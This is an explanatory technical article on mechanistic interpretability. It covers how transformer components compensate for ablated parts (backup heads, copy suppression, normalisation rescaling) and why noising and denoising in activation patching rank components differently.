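The factor shrinks when the head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the vector and the replacement does not. This is likely when the head strongly raises the correct token's logit, because other components probably raise it too. An ablation that lengthened the vector would instead weaken every remaining contribution.

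Estimates of how much rescaling matters differ widely. Rushing and Nanda put it at around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, and stress that the figure is rough. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5 percent of the responses they checked.

### Why the total effect is not enough

The total effect is 0 in four of the toy examples: the idle part, the two sufficient parts, the complete backup and the rescaled vector. A researcher who measures only the total effect cannot tell whether the network compensated for a loss or no loss occurred.

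This problem arose in research on tabular foundation models, transformers that predict missing entries in a table. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) studied six of these models and reported substantial redundancy across their layers. They skipped one layer at a time and found that the predictions often got worse just after the skipped layer and then recovered. The later layers may have responded to the missing layer, or they may have done what they would have done anyway, with the skipped layer adding little to the final prediction.

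Measuring the direct effect as well helps distinguish these explanations. If D is large and T is close to 0, something made up for the loss. If both are close to 0, the output contributed little directly in the first place. In a later experiment on four tabular models, every model had more layers with little effect of either kind than layers that showed repair.

### Why both effects together are not enough

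A partial backup can produce the same figures as a counterweight. Let y = a + b, with a = 1 and b = 0.8(1 − a). Removing a raises b from 0 to 0.8, so y falls from 1 to 0.8 and T = 0.2. With b held at its original value of 0, y falls to 0, so D = 1. The compensation is 0.8, as it was for the counterweight.

The intact output is 1 with the backup and 0.2 with the counterweight, but researchers can't use this difference to tell them apart in a real network, where many other components contribute to the output. If those other components add 0.8 in the network with the counterweight, removing the earlier component lowers y from 1 to 0.8 in both networks. The researcher has to look at the later component's own contribution, which rises from 0 to 0.8 for the backup and from −0.8 to 0 for the counterweight.

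Even this comparison uses only two values of a, so the equation b = 1 − a fits both a backup that contributes nothing until a is gone and a component that always adds 1 and subtracts whatever a contributes, which is a counterweight plus a constant. Ahmad and colleagues point out that a deletion alone cannot distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion to the change. Testing intermediate values of a can distinguish them. At a = 0.5, a proportional response gives b = 0.5, while a backup that switches on only when a falls below 0.2 still gives 0.

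The result is also ambiguous when the total and direct effects are both 0. The part may be idle, overdetermining or an unused backup, or its loss may have been repaired further upstream. For example, let the output be y = m, with m = a + b and b = 1 − a. When a is set to 0, b rises by the amount a lost, so neither m nor y changes. The direct effect on y is also 0, because a contributes to y only through m.

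The repair is visible only if the researcher treats m as the outcome, in which case D = 1 and T = 0. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their measure covers only the repair of direct effects. This limitation matters for components such as the S-inhibition heads, which act mainly through later heads.

Mueller recommends activating components as well as removing them. The researcher sets a component to a high value on an input where it is normally inactive and checks whether the behaviour appears. It won't appear if the component is idle, but it will if the component is a backup or one of two that are each sufficient. This shows only that the component can produce the behaviour, not whether it did so on the original input.

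Removing a and b together is also informative, but it does not distinguish overdetermination from a backup. In both toy examples, y stays at 1 when either component is removed alone and falls to 0 when both are removed. Measuring b after removing only a does distinguish them, because b stays at 1 under overdetermination but rises from 0 to 1 if it is a backup.

| Situation | Toy equation (a = 1 unless stated) | D | T | C | Further measurement |
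|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle part | y = b, b = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Activate a where it is normally inactive, and remove it along with other components: neither makes a difference |
| Two sufficient parts | y = max(a, b), b = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Remove b as well: y falls to 0, although b did not change when only a was gone |
| Dormant backup | y = a + b, b = 1 − a | 1 | 0 | 1 | Track b: it contributes about 0 in the intact network and rises after the ablation; intermediate values of a show whether it switches on or responds in proportion |
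| Counterweight | y = a + c, c = −0.8a | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Track c: it is negative in the intact network and shrinks towards 0 in proportion to a |
| Rescaling | y = (a + b)/S, a = b = 3, S falls from 10 to 5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | Hold S at its original value: the compensation disappears |

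## The experiments that found self-repair, and how each removed its parts

Most of the early evidence for self-repair comes from four studies published between 2022 and 2024. They removed different parts from different models and did not all replace them with the same thing. Some of the compensation they found came from attention heads that look like dormant backups, but much of it came from counterweights and rescaling.

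### Eight backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues came across the backup heads while checking whether their circuit was complete. Most classes of head had several members, so they removed all three name movers at once to see whether they had overlooked any others. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that contain three unrelated random names and so have no right answer. They took a separate average for each template so that every word kept its grammatical role. This average preserves the information that the head is outputting a name, but not which name. They chose not to replace the outputs with zeros, partly because doing so gave noisy results.

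The logit difference hardly fell, so the researchers measured the direct effect of every remaining head again. Several heads that had contributed little before were now the largest contributors. The researchers kept the eight heads that belonged to no other class and changed the logit difference by more than 2 percent, a threshold they say they chose arbitrarily.

Only four of the eight heads behave much like name movers. Two give equal attention to Mary and John and copy both names, and the other two attend mainly to "John", the wrong answer. So the eight heads have the size of their effect after the knockout in common, but they may work in quite different ways.

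The knockout could not have changed the output of two of the backup heads. Both are in layer 9, as are two of the three name movers; the third is in layer 10. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so none of the name movers feeds into these two backup heads. If their influence on the answer grew, later MLP layers or the final normalisation must have caused it.

Some of the compensation came from other classes of heads. The two negative name movers opposed the right answer less than before, and one of them, head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), began to support it. The logit difference therefore fell only a little because of both the backup heads and this weaker opposition. Wang and colleagues did not know why the model could compensate, but they guessed that dropout had trained it to work with missing parts.

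### Whole layers in a model trained without dropout

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, based on the company's Chinchilla design. They had wanted to automate ablation studies, and noticed that the network's computations changed as they removed parts of it. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. Each prompt stops just before the fact. For example, one about the baseball player Honus Wagner stops before naming the sport he plays.

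They replaced a whole attention layer's output at the last token position with that layer's output from another prompt. The results varied a lot with the choice of prompt, so they repeated each ablation with 15 prompts and averaged the effects. They measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest, relative to the average logit.

McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect of an ablation to be at least as large as the direct effect, because later layers would also lose information they needed. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, removing attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more to the top token, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

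Late MLP layers also responded to the ablation. Many of them lowered the logit of the top token in the intact model, and they lowered it less once an attention layer that promoted the token was ablated. McGrath and colleagues call this opposition erasure. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

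The removed layer's direct effect tracked compensation most closely at layer 23, where it explained 92 percent of the variation. But almost all the compensation at that layer came from MLP layers reducing their opposition, so the study's most regular result mainly describes that mechanism. Other attention layers contributed more when the removed layer was earlier in the network.

McGrath and colleagues also tested the dropout hypothesis, since DeepMind had trained this model without dropout or any other method that randomly skips parts. They showed that self-repair can arise without dropout. They say this disproved the hypothesis, but dropout may still have contributed to self-repair in GPT-2. They conjecture instead that training updates may occasionally break a component, which would reward a network for coping without it.

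### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues explained a large part of the compensation on the name task. They studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it mostly performs one three-step operation. Their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war".

1. Earlier components predict that a word already in the text will come next, here "love".
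2. That prediction is now in the residual stream at "and", where it shapes the head's query, so the head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more probable.

On the name task, the name movers predict "Mary", so the head attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. Without the name movers, that prediction is much weaker, so the head suppresses it less.

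Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For 85 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. McDougall and colleagues also deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, and 77 percent of its effect on the model's predictions remained. On the name task, they replaced what the two negative heads receive from the name movers with activations from sentences with random names. The heads then attended almost equally to Mary and John.

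To measure how much of the self-repair this explains, they removed the three name movers and recorded how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of the total change.

The backup heads work in the opposite way. The name movers' output makes them attend less to the name being copied, so when that output is removed, they attend to the name more and raise its logit. It is unclear which part of the output they respond to. When McDougall and colleagues removed the part that directly predicts "Mary", most backup heads behaved much as before, so something else in the output must be reducing their attention to the name. Even the negative heads depend only partly on the direct prediction.

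Copy suppression is useful in an intact model. Head 10.7 lowers the model's average loss, and removing its direct contribution turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. So at least this 39 percent can be explained without assuming that training prepares a network for missing name movers. The other negative head, in the next layer, acts as a backup for head 10.7. If head 10.7 is missing, the copied prediction remains, and the later head suppresses it more strongly.

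### Single heads on ordinary text

The first three studies drew their evidence of self-repair from narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda used general text from The Pile, a large training dataset, and tested models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They removed one attention head at a time by replacing its output with its output on unrelated text, then measured the logit of the correct next token. Most heads contribute little on most tokens, so many of the measurements used only the 2 percent of tokens on which a head's direct effect was largest.

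Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens there was almost none, and on others the compensation exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the total effect had no clear relationship to the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda conclude that no simple rule, such as 70 percent repair for every late head, fits the data.

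When the researchers held all later attention heads and MLP layers at their original outputs and let only the final normalisation respond, a significant part of the lost logit still came back. They had expected the later heads and MLP layers to do nearly all the repairing. The clearest case is a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. In Pythia models, each layer's attention heads and MLP work in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after this head, yet ablating the head still produced self-repair.

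Rushing and Nanda's estimate of about 30 percent for normalisation depends heavily on how they averaged. For each token, they divided the compensation from normalisation by the head's direct effect, then capped the result between 0 and 100 percent so that a few extreme values wouldn't dominate the average. They note that an average of 30 percent could partly mean that normalisation compensates for more than the whole direct effect on 30 percent of tokens. They also describe the figure in some places as a share of the direct effect and in others as a share of the self-repair, which can differ a lot. If later components and normalisation together made up for half of a head's direct effect, 30 percent of the direct effect would be 60 percent of the self-repair.

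Within the MLP layers, a few neurons did much of the repair. When Rushing and Nanda removed one head from Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired most, out of 11,008 in the final MLP layer, made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. In Pythia-160M, the neuron that repaired most usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. This is anti-erasure, the same pattern McGrath and colleagues had found in whole MLP layers.

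The neurons that contribute most to self-repair change from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest contributors on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined. Many other neurons changed slightly, some in each direction, and these changes largely cancelled out. So a few neurons can account for most of the net repair even though the ablation affected a large part of the layer.

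Rushing and Nanda offer a tentative explanation of self-repair, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Many components can do the same task, and each does it unless an earlier component has signaled that it is done. If the component that normally does the task is removed, its signal is missing, so a later component does the task instead. In support, they found a head in GPT-2 medium that contributes less when its own output is added to its input. They also note evidence against the hypothesis, including that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired.

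### Opposition between layers without any ablation

Layers often counteract each other even in undamaged networks. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven families of open models, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network partly reversed what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way.

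They then varied how much of one layer's contribution reached the next layer. The opposition changed roughly linearly, strengthening when they doubled the contribution and weakening when they reduced it. When they removed the contribution completely, the next layer often began to write in the same direction as the removed contribution, most strongly in early layers. The same layer can therefore look like a counterweight in the intact network and a backup after an ablation, although its response changes smoothly throughout. Patrawala and colleagues warn that complete removal puts the model in a state that does not occur in normal use, and that the reversal may have a separate cause.

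This cannot explain the results on the name task, because GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern. It also differs from the erasure that McGrath and colleagues found, which was in late layers and concerned the logit of a single token. But it means that components normally oppose each other in many language models, and any ablation that removes one side can produce compensation.

### Which differences come from the ablation method

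| Study | Model | Text | Part removed | Replacement | Outcome | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Name task | Three heads together | Mean over random-name sentences | Logit difference | Falls by 5% |
| McGrath and colleagues | 7B Chinchilla-type model | Factual prompts | One attention layer | Outputs from 15 other prompts | Logit of the top token | About 70% of the loss restored in middle layers |
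| McDougall and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Name task | Three heads together | Mean | Each later head's share of the logit difference | 39% of the repair from two negative heads |
| Rushing and Nanda | Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models | General text | One head | Output on unrelated text | Logit of the correct token | Partial repair that varies by token |

The figures in the last column measure different things. The 5 percent is a fall in the whole model's logit difference, while the 70 percent is the share of one layer's lost contribution that was recovered. Even with a common measure, comparing the four studies would not isolate the effect of the replacement value, because no two of them differ only in that. If repair looks more complete in GPT-2 small than on general text, the replacement value could be the reason, but so could the number of heads removed, the model, or the use of sentences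 that all require the same operation.

Rushing and Nanda directly compared three methods by removing the same head from Pythia-160M, on the same text, with resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation. On the tokens where the head mattered most, the final normalisation's scaling factor shrank in 91 percent of cases with resampling, 99 percent with mean ablation and 100 percent with zero ablation. For another head in the model's last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. But for one head in GPT-2 small, all three methods changed the scaling factor by similar amounts.

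The ablation method can change how much repair comes from normalisation, at least for some heads. A researcher who sets a head's output to zero may report more self-repair than one who resamples it, even if every later head and neuron responds the same way. None of the four studies ran a comparable test for backup heads or for anti-erasure.

The size of the removed part may matter less than Rushing and Nanda first thought. McGrath and colleagues had found only a weak relationship between direct and total effects across most layers, and Rushing and Nanda suspected that removing an entire layer was too drastic. When they removed single heads instead, the relationship was similarly weak. However, they also used different models and text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

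Experiments found compensation with both mean and resampled replacement outputs, in single heads and whole layers, and on narrow tasks and general text, so it is unlikely to be a side effect of one particular replacement value.

### Tabular models

Evidence from outside language is more mixed. Balef and colleagues skipped layers in tabular models, which amounts to zero ablation of a whole layer. To track the effect, they trained a separate decoder for each layer to turn its internal state into a prediction. The recovery they reported was clearest in TabPFN(v2) and generally did not occur when the first layer was skipped.

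The dip before the recovery is hard to interpret because each decoder was trained on the states of an intact network. It may misread a state that lacks one layer's contribution even if the useful information is still there. The performance measure, ROC-AUC, also depends only on whether the model ranks the rows of a table in the right order, so a model can recover its full score while its predictions remain less confident.

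The later experiment measured direct and total effects in four tabular models on 15 classification datasets. It used resampling instead of skipping and measured the effects on the gap between the logits of the right and wrong labels. For each layer on each dataset, the researchers checked for redundancy, which they defined as both effects being small, and repair, which they defined as a large direct effect with a small total effect.

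| Model | Repair | Both effects small | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM | 2% | 78% | 20% |
| Mitra | 2% | 44% | 54% |
| TabICL | 0% | 41% | 59% |
| LimiX-2M | 11% | 16% | 73% |

The researchers also looked for a layer where compensation rises steadily with the direct effect, as it does at layer 23 in the Chinchilla-type model, but found none. The strongest relationship was in TabICL, where the direct effect explained 58 percent of the variation at one layer, but there later layers added to the damage instead of compensating for it. In the other three models the relationship was close to zero.

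These results cast doubt on self-repair in the four models, but they do not refute Balef and colleagues. The two experiments used different ablation methods and measured different outcomes, and only LimiX-2M and TabICL appear in both. TabPFN(v2), which showed the clearest recovery, was not in the later experiment. Testing whether the ablation method explains the disagreement would require both skipping and resampling the same layers of the same model, and measuring the same outcome each time.

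Balef and colleagues also found evidence that layers in these models do overlapping work. They trained a small tabular model with a single layer and ran its output back through that layer up to six times. This model performed almost as well as one with six separate layers, and clearly better than a single layer applied once. If the layers of a larger model also refine a prediction in similar steps, skipping one might do little harm because the remaining steps are nearly enough, even if no later layer compensates for the missing one.

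## Activation patching: why corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted run disagree

The experiments described so far start with a network that works and damage part of it. Researchers can also start with a run that gives the wrong answer and repair one component. The two experiments often produce very different importance scores for the same component, partly because of redundancy.

Both experiments are forms of activation patching, in which a researcher copies a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. The model shows the behaviour of interest on the clean prompt but not on the corrupted prompt, which is otherwise similar. On the name task, the clean prompt might be the sentence about Mary and John, and the corrupted prompt might be the same sentence with Alice, Bob and Charlie in the three name positions.

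To noise a component, a researcher:

1. runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves the component's activation;
2. runs the model on the clean prompt, but overwrites the component's activation with the saved one;
3. lets all later components respond, and measures how far the logit difference falls.

To denoise a component, the researcher:

1. runs the model on the clean prompt and saves the component's activation;
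2. runs the model on the corrupted prompt, but overwrites the component's activation with the saved one;
3. lets all later components respond, and measures how far the logit difference rises.

Researchers often divide the patch's effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. A score of 0 then means the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 means it completely broke or restored the behaviour.

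Noising is the same operation as counterfactual ablation. It shows whether the behaviour requires a component's clean activation when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt. Denoising shows whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour when the rest of the model runs on the corrupted prompt.

Denoising one component can restore the answer even when the answer also depends on earlier components, because a clean activation already contains their work. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the vectors for both words are all necessary. Denoising the neuron alone restores the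 answer, because its saved activation reflects both words. Denoising the head alone does not, because the word in the position of "Peace" is still random. Noising therefore finds every part that the answer depends on, while denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit that is enough to produce it.

### Gates with values of 0 and 1

Logic gates illustrate how the two scores can differ. Let a and b be two components that are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1, and an AND gate outputs 1 only if both are. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third type, the ADDER, which outputs a + b.

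| Gate | Clean run (a = 1, b = 1) | Corrupted run (a = 0, b = 0) | Noising a (a = 0, b = 1) | Denoising a (a = 1, b = 0) | Noising score | Denoising score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The scores for b are the same. Noising either part of the OR gate has no effect because the other part still works, while denoising either part restores the full output. In the AND gate, noising either part breaks the behaviour, while denoising only one part has no effect because the other is still corrupted.

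Networks can easily build such gates. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with 0. If s = a + b, then ReLU(s − 1) is an AND gate and 1 − ReLU(1 − s) is an OR gate.

A component with a dormant backup gets the same scores as a component of an OR gate. Suppose a component outputs a, a later head outputs b = max(0, u − a), and y = a + b, where a and u are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. In the clean run, b is 0. Noising a raises b to 1, so y stays at 1 and the score is 0. Denoising a raises y from 0 to 1, so the score is 1. These scores therefore don't distinguish a dormant backup from a second component that was active all along. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, but note that real backups usually compensate only in part, so noising still has some effect.

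A counterweight gives a different result. In the toy equation y = a + c, with c = −0.8a, y is 0.2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Noising a removes the whole 0.2 and denoising a restores it, so both scores are 1 and the gap between them is 0. For two parts that each suffice, the gap is as large as it can be. Compensation was 0.8 for the counterweight and 0 for the two sufficient parts, so each measure detects something that the other misses.

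*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) compares patching a part with removing it from the network's weights, for any number of redundant parts. If several parts each carry enough information to change the answer, patching in any one of them changes it, but removing any one may not. The paper proves that, without further assumptions, neither effect limits the size of the other.

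### The interaction term

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a formula for the difference between the two effects. Let Y(rest, component) be the model's output, where 1 marks a state from the clean prompt and 0 marks one from the corrupted prompt. The clean run is then Y(1, 1), the corrupted run is Y(0, 0), noising gives Y(1, 0), and denoising gives Y(0, 1).

- Noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)
- Denoising effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)
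- Interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

The noising effect therefore equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. The interaction is −1 for the OR gate, 1 for the AND gate and 0 for the ADDER. A negative interaction means the component raises the output less when the rest of the model is clean than when it is corrupted, and a positive one means it raises the output more.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues take their terms from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides a cause's effect among the routes by which it acts. They call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect and the noising effect the natural indirect effect. "Indirect" describes the prompt's influence on the output through the component, and is unrelated to the component's direct effect on the logits. The names vary between authors. When Judea Pearl introduced the natural indirect effect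 in 2001, he defined it as what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect.

*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a medical example of the same kind of interaction from Pearl and Mackenzie. A drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero and the whole benefit comes from the interaction, as in an AND gate.

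Any component of a transformer can interact with the others because they all add their outputs to the residual stream. Patching a head changes only its own term in this sum. Everything that bypasses the head, including the outputs of earlier components and of other heads in the same layer, still comes from the original prompt. Later layers process the sum through attention, MLPs and normalisation, which are all nonlinear, so the effect of the head's term can depend on the rest of the sum.

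If the later layers were linear, the interaction would be zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit on its size:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δM‖ × ‖δB‖ × K

Here δM is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δB is the change in everything that bypasses the component. K is the greatest curvature (how quickly the slope changes) of the function that the later layers compute, in the region between the four runs.

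Suppose the component contributes 1 on the clean prompt, the bypass contributes 2, both contribute 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the later layers square the sum. The output is 9 in the clean run, 4 after noising the component, 1 after denoising it and 0 in the corrupted run. The noising effect is therefore 5 and the denoising effect is 1. The interaction is the difference between them, 4, which equals the limit: the product of the component's change (1), the bypass's change (2) and the second derivative of the square (2). If the later layers doubled the sum instead, both effects would be 2.

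Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the activations of six heads from their clean to their corrupted values, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. They also looked at 129 small transformers compiled from human-written programs, which researchers use to test circuit-finding methods. In 99 of them the interaction was practically zero for every component, so a method can do well on these models without having to handle interactions.

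### How far the two rankings diverge

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head by its noising effect and again by its denoising effect, then measured how well the two rankings agreed.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Name task, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
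| Predicting a later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Name task, random names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Name task, random names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Predicting a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The rankings agree best when the clean and corrupted prompts are very similar, as the limit on the interaction suggests. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which brought mediation analysis to language models, reported that the total effect on gender bias was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, and called this surprising in a nonlinear model. Its prompts differed by a single pronoun, which may explain the result.

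On the name task, the disagreement includes the most important heads. The rank correlation over all heads can't show this by itself, because it gives as much weight to the many heads that do almost nothing as to the few that matter, so a low value could mostly reflect a reshuffling of unimportant heads. The next table gives averages, in units of logit difference, over 1,000 pairs of prompts with random names in the corrupted version.

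| Head | Class | Denoising effect (rank of 144) | Interaction | Noising effect (rank of 144) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 (3) | −0.443 | 0.378 (10) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5) |
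| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect in the model, but the interaction cancels almost nine tenths of it. Noising head 9.6 improves the model's score, although denoising it helps more than denoising any other head except 9.9. Noising also under-ranks the four backup heads that behave most like name movers, which rank between 4th and 12th under denoising but between 15th and 128th under noising.

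Denoising misses a different set of heads. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads rank among the top 26 under noising, but only head 5.5 does under denoising. (The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads.) These nine heads detect the repeated "John" so that the name movers attend to "Mary" instead. The corrupted prompt contains neither name for the name movers to copy, so restoring the repetition signal can hardly change the difference between the two names' logits.

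Neither direction gives the correct ranking, because noising measures a component's effect when the rest of the model is working and denoising measures it when the rest is not. Keeping only the top 26 heads by noising effect would drop a name mover and four of the eight backups, while keeping the top 26 by denoising effect would drop eight of the nine heads that detect the repetition. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction as a finding. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015), which they follow, argued that epidemiologists should stop treating interaction as a nuisance.

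The sign of the interaction alone can't identify redundancy. Head 10.7 has a positive interaction, like part of an AND gate, but it lowers the score in both directions. A negative interaction is also ambiguous. In the clean run, noising a name mover weakens copy suppression by head 10.7, which makes the noising effect smaller. In a corrupted run without "Mary", head 10.7 has no earlier "Mary" to attend to, so it offsets little of the denoised name mover's effect. Some of head 9.9's interaction of −2.281 may therefore come from a counterweight. The proportional counterweight in the toy example had no interaction, but head 10.7 acts as a counterweight only when the name is in the prompt. Ahmad and colleagues trace much apparent self-repair to opposition already present in the intact model. They describe their measure of that opposition as related to the interaction term.

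An AND-like gap also appears in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which studies how a language model weighs present against future rewards. The most important component, the attention layer in layer 24, scored about 0.56 under noising and much less under denoising, across 71 pairs of prompts.

### What the corrupted prompt changes

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates those that handle the language and may miss the ones that recall the fact. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, says the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

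On the name task, Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to change the names, each of which brings out different components. If the clean prompt has the names Mary, John and John, in that order, the options include:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What has changed | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | The right answer and its position | Components that carry the name or the position |
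| John, Mary, Mary | The right answer, but not its position | Components that carry the name |
| Mary, John, Alice | No name occurs twice | Components that detect the repetition |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the names, and no name occurs twice | Components of all these kinds |

They recommend small changes to the prompt for exploring a model, partly because these make denoising more sensitive and noising less so. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

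Small changes to the prompt also bring the two rankings closer together, but they do not make either ranking more complete. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the names instead of replacing them with random ones, the noising and denoising rankings nearly matched. But none of the four induction heads then ranked in the top 26 under noising, although head 5.5 had ranked second with random names. Both prompts now contained a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition probably did much the same on each.

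The corruption method affects the results even when researchers patch in only one direction. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) denoised every head on the name task after corrupting the second "John", either by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding random noise to its vector. They measured the probability of the right name. With replacement, patching identified one of the three name movers, three of the four S-inhibition heads and neither of the two main duplicate-token heads. With noise, it identified no name movers, two S-inhibition heads and one duplicate-token head. Zhang and Nanda prefer replacement because they suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms.

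A corrupted prompt can also make a component look redundant when it isn't. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) examines a transformer with 12 layers, or blocks, that predicts a galaxy's redshift, which indicates its distance, from the galaxy's brightness and an image. In the corrupted run, each galaxy kept its own brightness data but got another galaxy's image. Noising the first block removed 99 percent of the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, and denoising it restored almost all of the gap. Noising the second block removed 3.6 percent of the gap, while denoising it restored 54 percent.

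The second block was neither a spare for the first nor dispensable, although these results make it look like part of an OR gate. The corrupted run had fallen to an unusually low baseline. Accuracy here is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The model scored 0.931 with the right image, 0.869 with brightness alone and −0.127 with the wrong image. Denoising the second block left the score below 0.869, so it undid some of the harm from the wrong image but recovered none of the benefit of the right one. Noising it lowered the score from 0.931 to 0.892, a loss of 62 percent of that benefit.

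### Searching for circuits in both directions

Most automated methods for finding circuits use noising, so they tend to miss redundant parts. Chen and colleagues trace how this happens in three kinds of search for important edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another.

A well-known example is ACDC, the algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It works backwards from the output, corrupts one edge at a time, and leaves the edge corrupted if the output barely changes. At an OR gate with inputs a and b, it might corrupt the edge from a first, see no change, and discard it. When it then corrupts the edge from b, the output changes sharply because the edge from a is already gone, so it keeps the edge from b. The search order determines which of the two equally good edges the finished circuit contains. Methods that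 learn a mask over all the edges also keep only one, since a second would make the circuit larger without improving it. Methods that estimate each edge's effect from gradients, with all the others intact, miss both edges.

Chen and colleagues propose searching for edges with both noising and denoising, then comparing the results. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, edges found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and edges found by both belong to ADDERs.

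These labels were checked in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one OR edge did little damage. Removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one.

On the name task and two others, Chen and colleagues also compared circuits found by noising alone with circuits of the same size found by both noising and denoising. Removing the combined circuits did more damage to the model, which suggests that fewer backup components were left behind. The combined searches also gave more consistent results when repeated. But the combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour no better than the noising circuits did, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their advantage hard to demonstrate. This is expected with OR gates, because a circuit that contains only one part of the gate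 already gives the right output.

In the name circuit, the OR edges into a component came almost entirely from heads of the same class, such as several induction heads feeding the same S-inhibition head. AND edges usually came from different classes, as when an induction head depended on both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. This fits the idea that OR gates join interchangeable parts. The support is independent because Wang and colleagues had assigned the classes by hand.

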